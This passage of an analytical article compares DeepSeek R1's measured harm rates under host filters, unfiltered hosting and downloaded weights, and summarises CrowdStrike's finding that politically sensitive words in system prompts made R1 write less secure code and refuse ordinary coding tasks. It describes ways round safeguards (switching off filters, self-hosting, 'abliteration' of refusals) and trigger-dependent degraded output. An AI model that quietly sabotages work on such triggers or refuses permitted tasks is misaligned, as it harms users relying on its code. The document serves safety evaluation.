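DeepSeek's results can't simply be transferred to other hosts. PointGuard AI found that Azure's filters reduced R1's failure rate on prompt injection from 57.1% to 40%, so the filters accounted for 28.5% of the failures that the model and filters together prevented. This share can be misleading by itself. In AppSOC's malware tests, Azure's filters had a share of 47%, but they reduced the failure rate only from 96.7% to 93.8%, and the model and filters together prevented only about six failures in every hundred tests.

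### Taking the wrapper away

A more practical test is to ask what remains when someone removes the wrapper.

| What the user does | What still protects against harm | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses R1 with DeepSeek's filter | Weights and filter | 8.5% plain, 4.3% jailbreaks |
| Rents R1 from Azure and opts out of filtering | Weights, and any monitoring by the host | 25.2% plain, 85.9% jailbreaks |
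| Rents R1 from Bedrock and attaches no guardrail | Weights, and any monitoring by the host | The same |
| Downloads R1 | Weights | The same |
| Downloads MAI-DS-R1 | Retrained weights | 20.9% of HarmBench answers, compared with Microsoft's 44.1% for R1 |
| Downloads either model and trains its refusals away | Very little | Not measured for the full models |

The unsafe rates for Azure, Bedrock and downloaded copies are DeepSeek's results for the model without a filter. They are three times as high as the rates for DeepSeek's filtered service on plain questions, and twenty times as high on jailbreaks.

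Unlike a filter, retraining still has an effect after someone downloads the model. In Microsoft's test, it prevented harmful answers to 23 of every 100 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek's filter prevented about 38 of every 100 in a similar test, but only on DeepSeek's own service. Microsoft warns on its catalogue page that R1's previous limitations, "including security considerations", remain in the retrained version.

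Safety trained into the weights can also be removed. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI warns that open-weight models are vulnerable to "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. CAISI therefore describes its results from prompts alone as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The same caution applies to every rate in the table for a downloaded model, since whoever downloads it can change the weights as well as the prompt.

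### Insecure code and political triggers

A content filter screens for harmful text, so it can miss harm in an ordinary-looking answer to an ordinary request, such as insecure code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote insecure code more often when the system prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

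CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran its own copy of the full 671-billion-parameter model so that no filter on DeepSeek's service could affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, websites and cryptography. They then varied details in the system prompt that had no bearing on the task. The prompts described the client R1 was writing code for, such as a bank, a hospital or a named American company, and some added a place or group, such as Taiwan, Tibet or the Uyghurs.

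There were 121 versions of the system prompt, including one without any additions. The researchers sent each combination of task and system prompt five times, for a total of

$$50\times 121\times 5=30{,}250$$

prompts per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). When a person scored 85 of the responses, the automatic judge proved 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

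In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", but the increase is 43%. It also found that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs.

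One task was to write a program that processes PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt named no client. With a financial institution in Tibet as the client, it put secret values directly into the code and used an insecure method to read users' data. The code also wasn't valid PHP, the intended language, but R1 described it as following "PayPal's best practices".

In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 protected passwords badly or not at all. The same kind of request for a football fan club also produced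 flaws, but much less serious ones.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 tasks and five repeats, each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so the gap between 19% and 27.2% is about 20 responses. If the responses were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tested 120 versions with added words, and about six of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. It reports that several results were statistically significant but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The repeated pattern across Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong is more convincing than any single rate.

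The result for Falun Gong is also too large to be chance. R1 refused to write code for the movement in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. R1's reasoning trace often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with pieces of code, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". CrowdStrike ran the weights without a filter, so the behaviour must come from the model.

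CrowdStrike doesn't know why the code gets worse, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect "emergent misalignment". This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it.

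Neither cloud filter is designed to catch this problem. The request is harmless, and the code contains no hatred, violence or sexual content. Azure's check for known source code looks for copying, and Amazon's content filters can check comments and variable names but don't test whether a login page works. A customer would need a code scanner or a human reviewer to catch it. CrowdStrike recommends testing an assistant thoroughly in the setting where it will be used.

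Running R1 on an American host doesn't help either, because the fault is in the weights. Retraining might help, since Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on about 350,000 examples on politically sensitive topics. But Microsoft's published programming tests measure whether the model's code works, not whether it is secure. The smaller distilled R1 with 70 billion parameters often showed even stronger biases in CrowdStrike's tests, and it is much easier to run without a host.

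Filters that check for harmful intent can similarly miss dangerous requests that don't express it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits step by step. Unlike the questions, the tasks had no overtly malicious framing.

### Does protection outside the weights count?

DeepSeek argues that services normally surround a model with further protection, so a fair comparison should include it. Its Nature supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, notes that the published results for competitors already combine the model's own safety with its maker's outside controls. On this view, it is unfair to call R1 uniquely dangerous after testing it without such controls and comparing it with competitors that have them.

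There is good evidence that closed models rely on wrappers too. OpenAI's service rejected 44.8% of the requests that Arrieta and colleagues sent to o3-mini, apparently before the model saw them. To measure the full abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, CAISI used versions without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, because those safeguards would have caused more refusals. Cisco, one of R1's harshest critics, also recommends protection outside the model.

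CAISI objects that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist jailbreaks. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 without DeepSeek's classifiers, whereas outsiders can't remove OpenAI's from GPT-5.5 because they can't download the model. DeepSeek largely concedes this, blaming the jailbreak problems of open models on the lack of a risk control system in local copies.

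Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They call for stronger safety training in open reasoning models because so many people can adapt them.

The best reply to CAISI and Zhou and colleagues is that a determined user can remove safety training as well as filters, so putting more safety into the weights may achieve less than expected. The full R1 also needs a machine with around eight high-end graphics chips, so most people will use it through a host, where a filter can work.

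This reply is partly right about the most capable attackers, but less so about everyone else. Retraining a model takes skill and computing power, but an attacker without them can copy a known jailbreak. The distilled versions also weaken the argument about hardware, since Arrieta and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter version on a server with a single graphics card. People can rent the full R1 from a host without turning on a filter.

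An open model can be harder to jailbreak than R1. In the *FlagEval Findings Report*, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a much smaller open-weight reasoning model from Microsoft, gave harmful responses to two of 96 jailbreak prompts (2.1%), compared with 38 (39.6%) for R1-0528. A smaller model may be less able to give a useful answer to a harmful request, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training can make ready-made jailbreaks much less effective.

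DeepSeek's argument is strongest for a company that controls its own product. The company's users can't switch off its filter, so both layers protect them, including users who mean no harm but would otherwise receive dangerous advice.

CAISI's argument is stronger for deliberate misuse, where someone seeking harmful answers can choose which copy of R1 to use. The filter's 85% share on jailbreaks applies only if the attacker stays on the filtered service. R1's weights avert only 14.1 of every 100 harmful responses to such prompts, so switching to an unfiltered copy removes nearly all of the protection.
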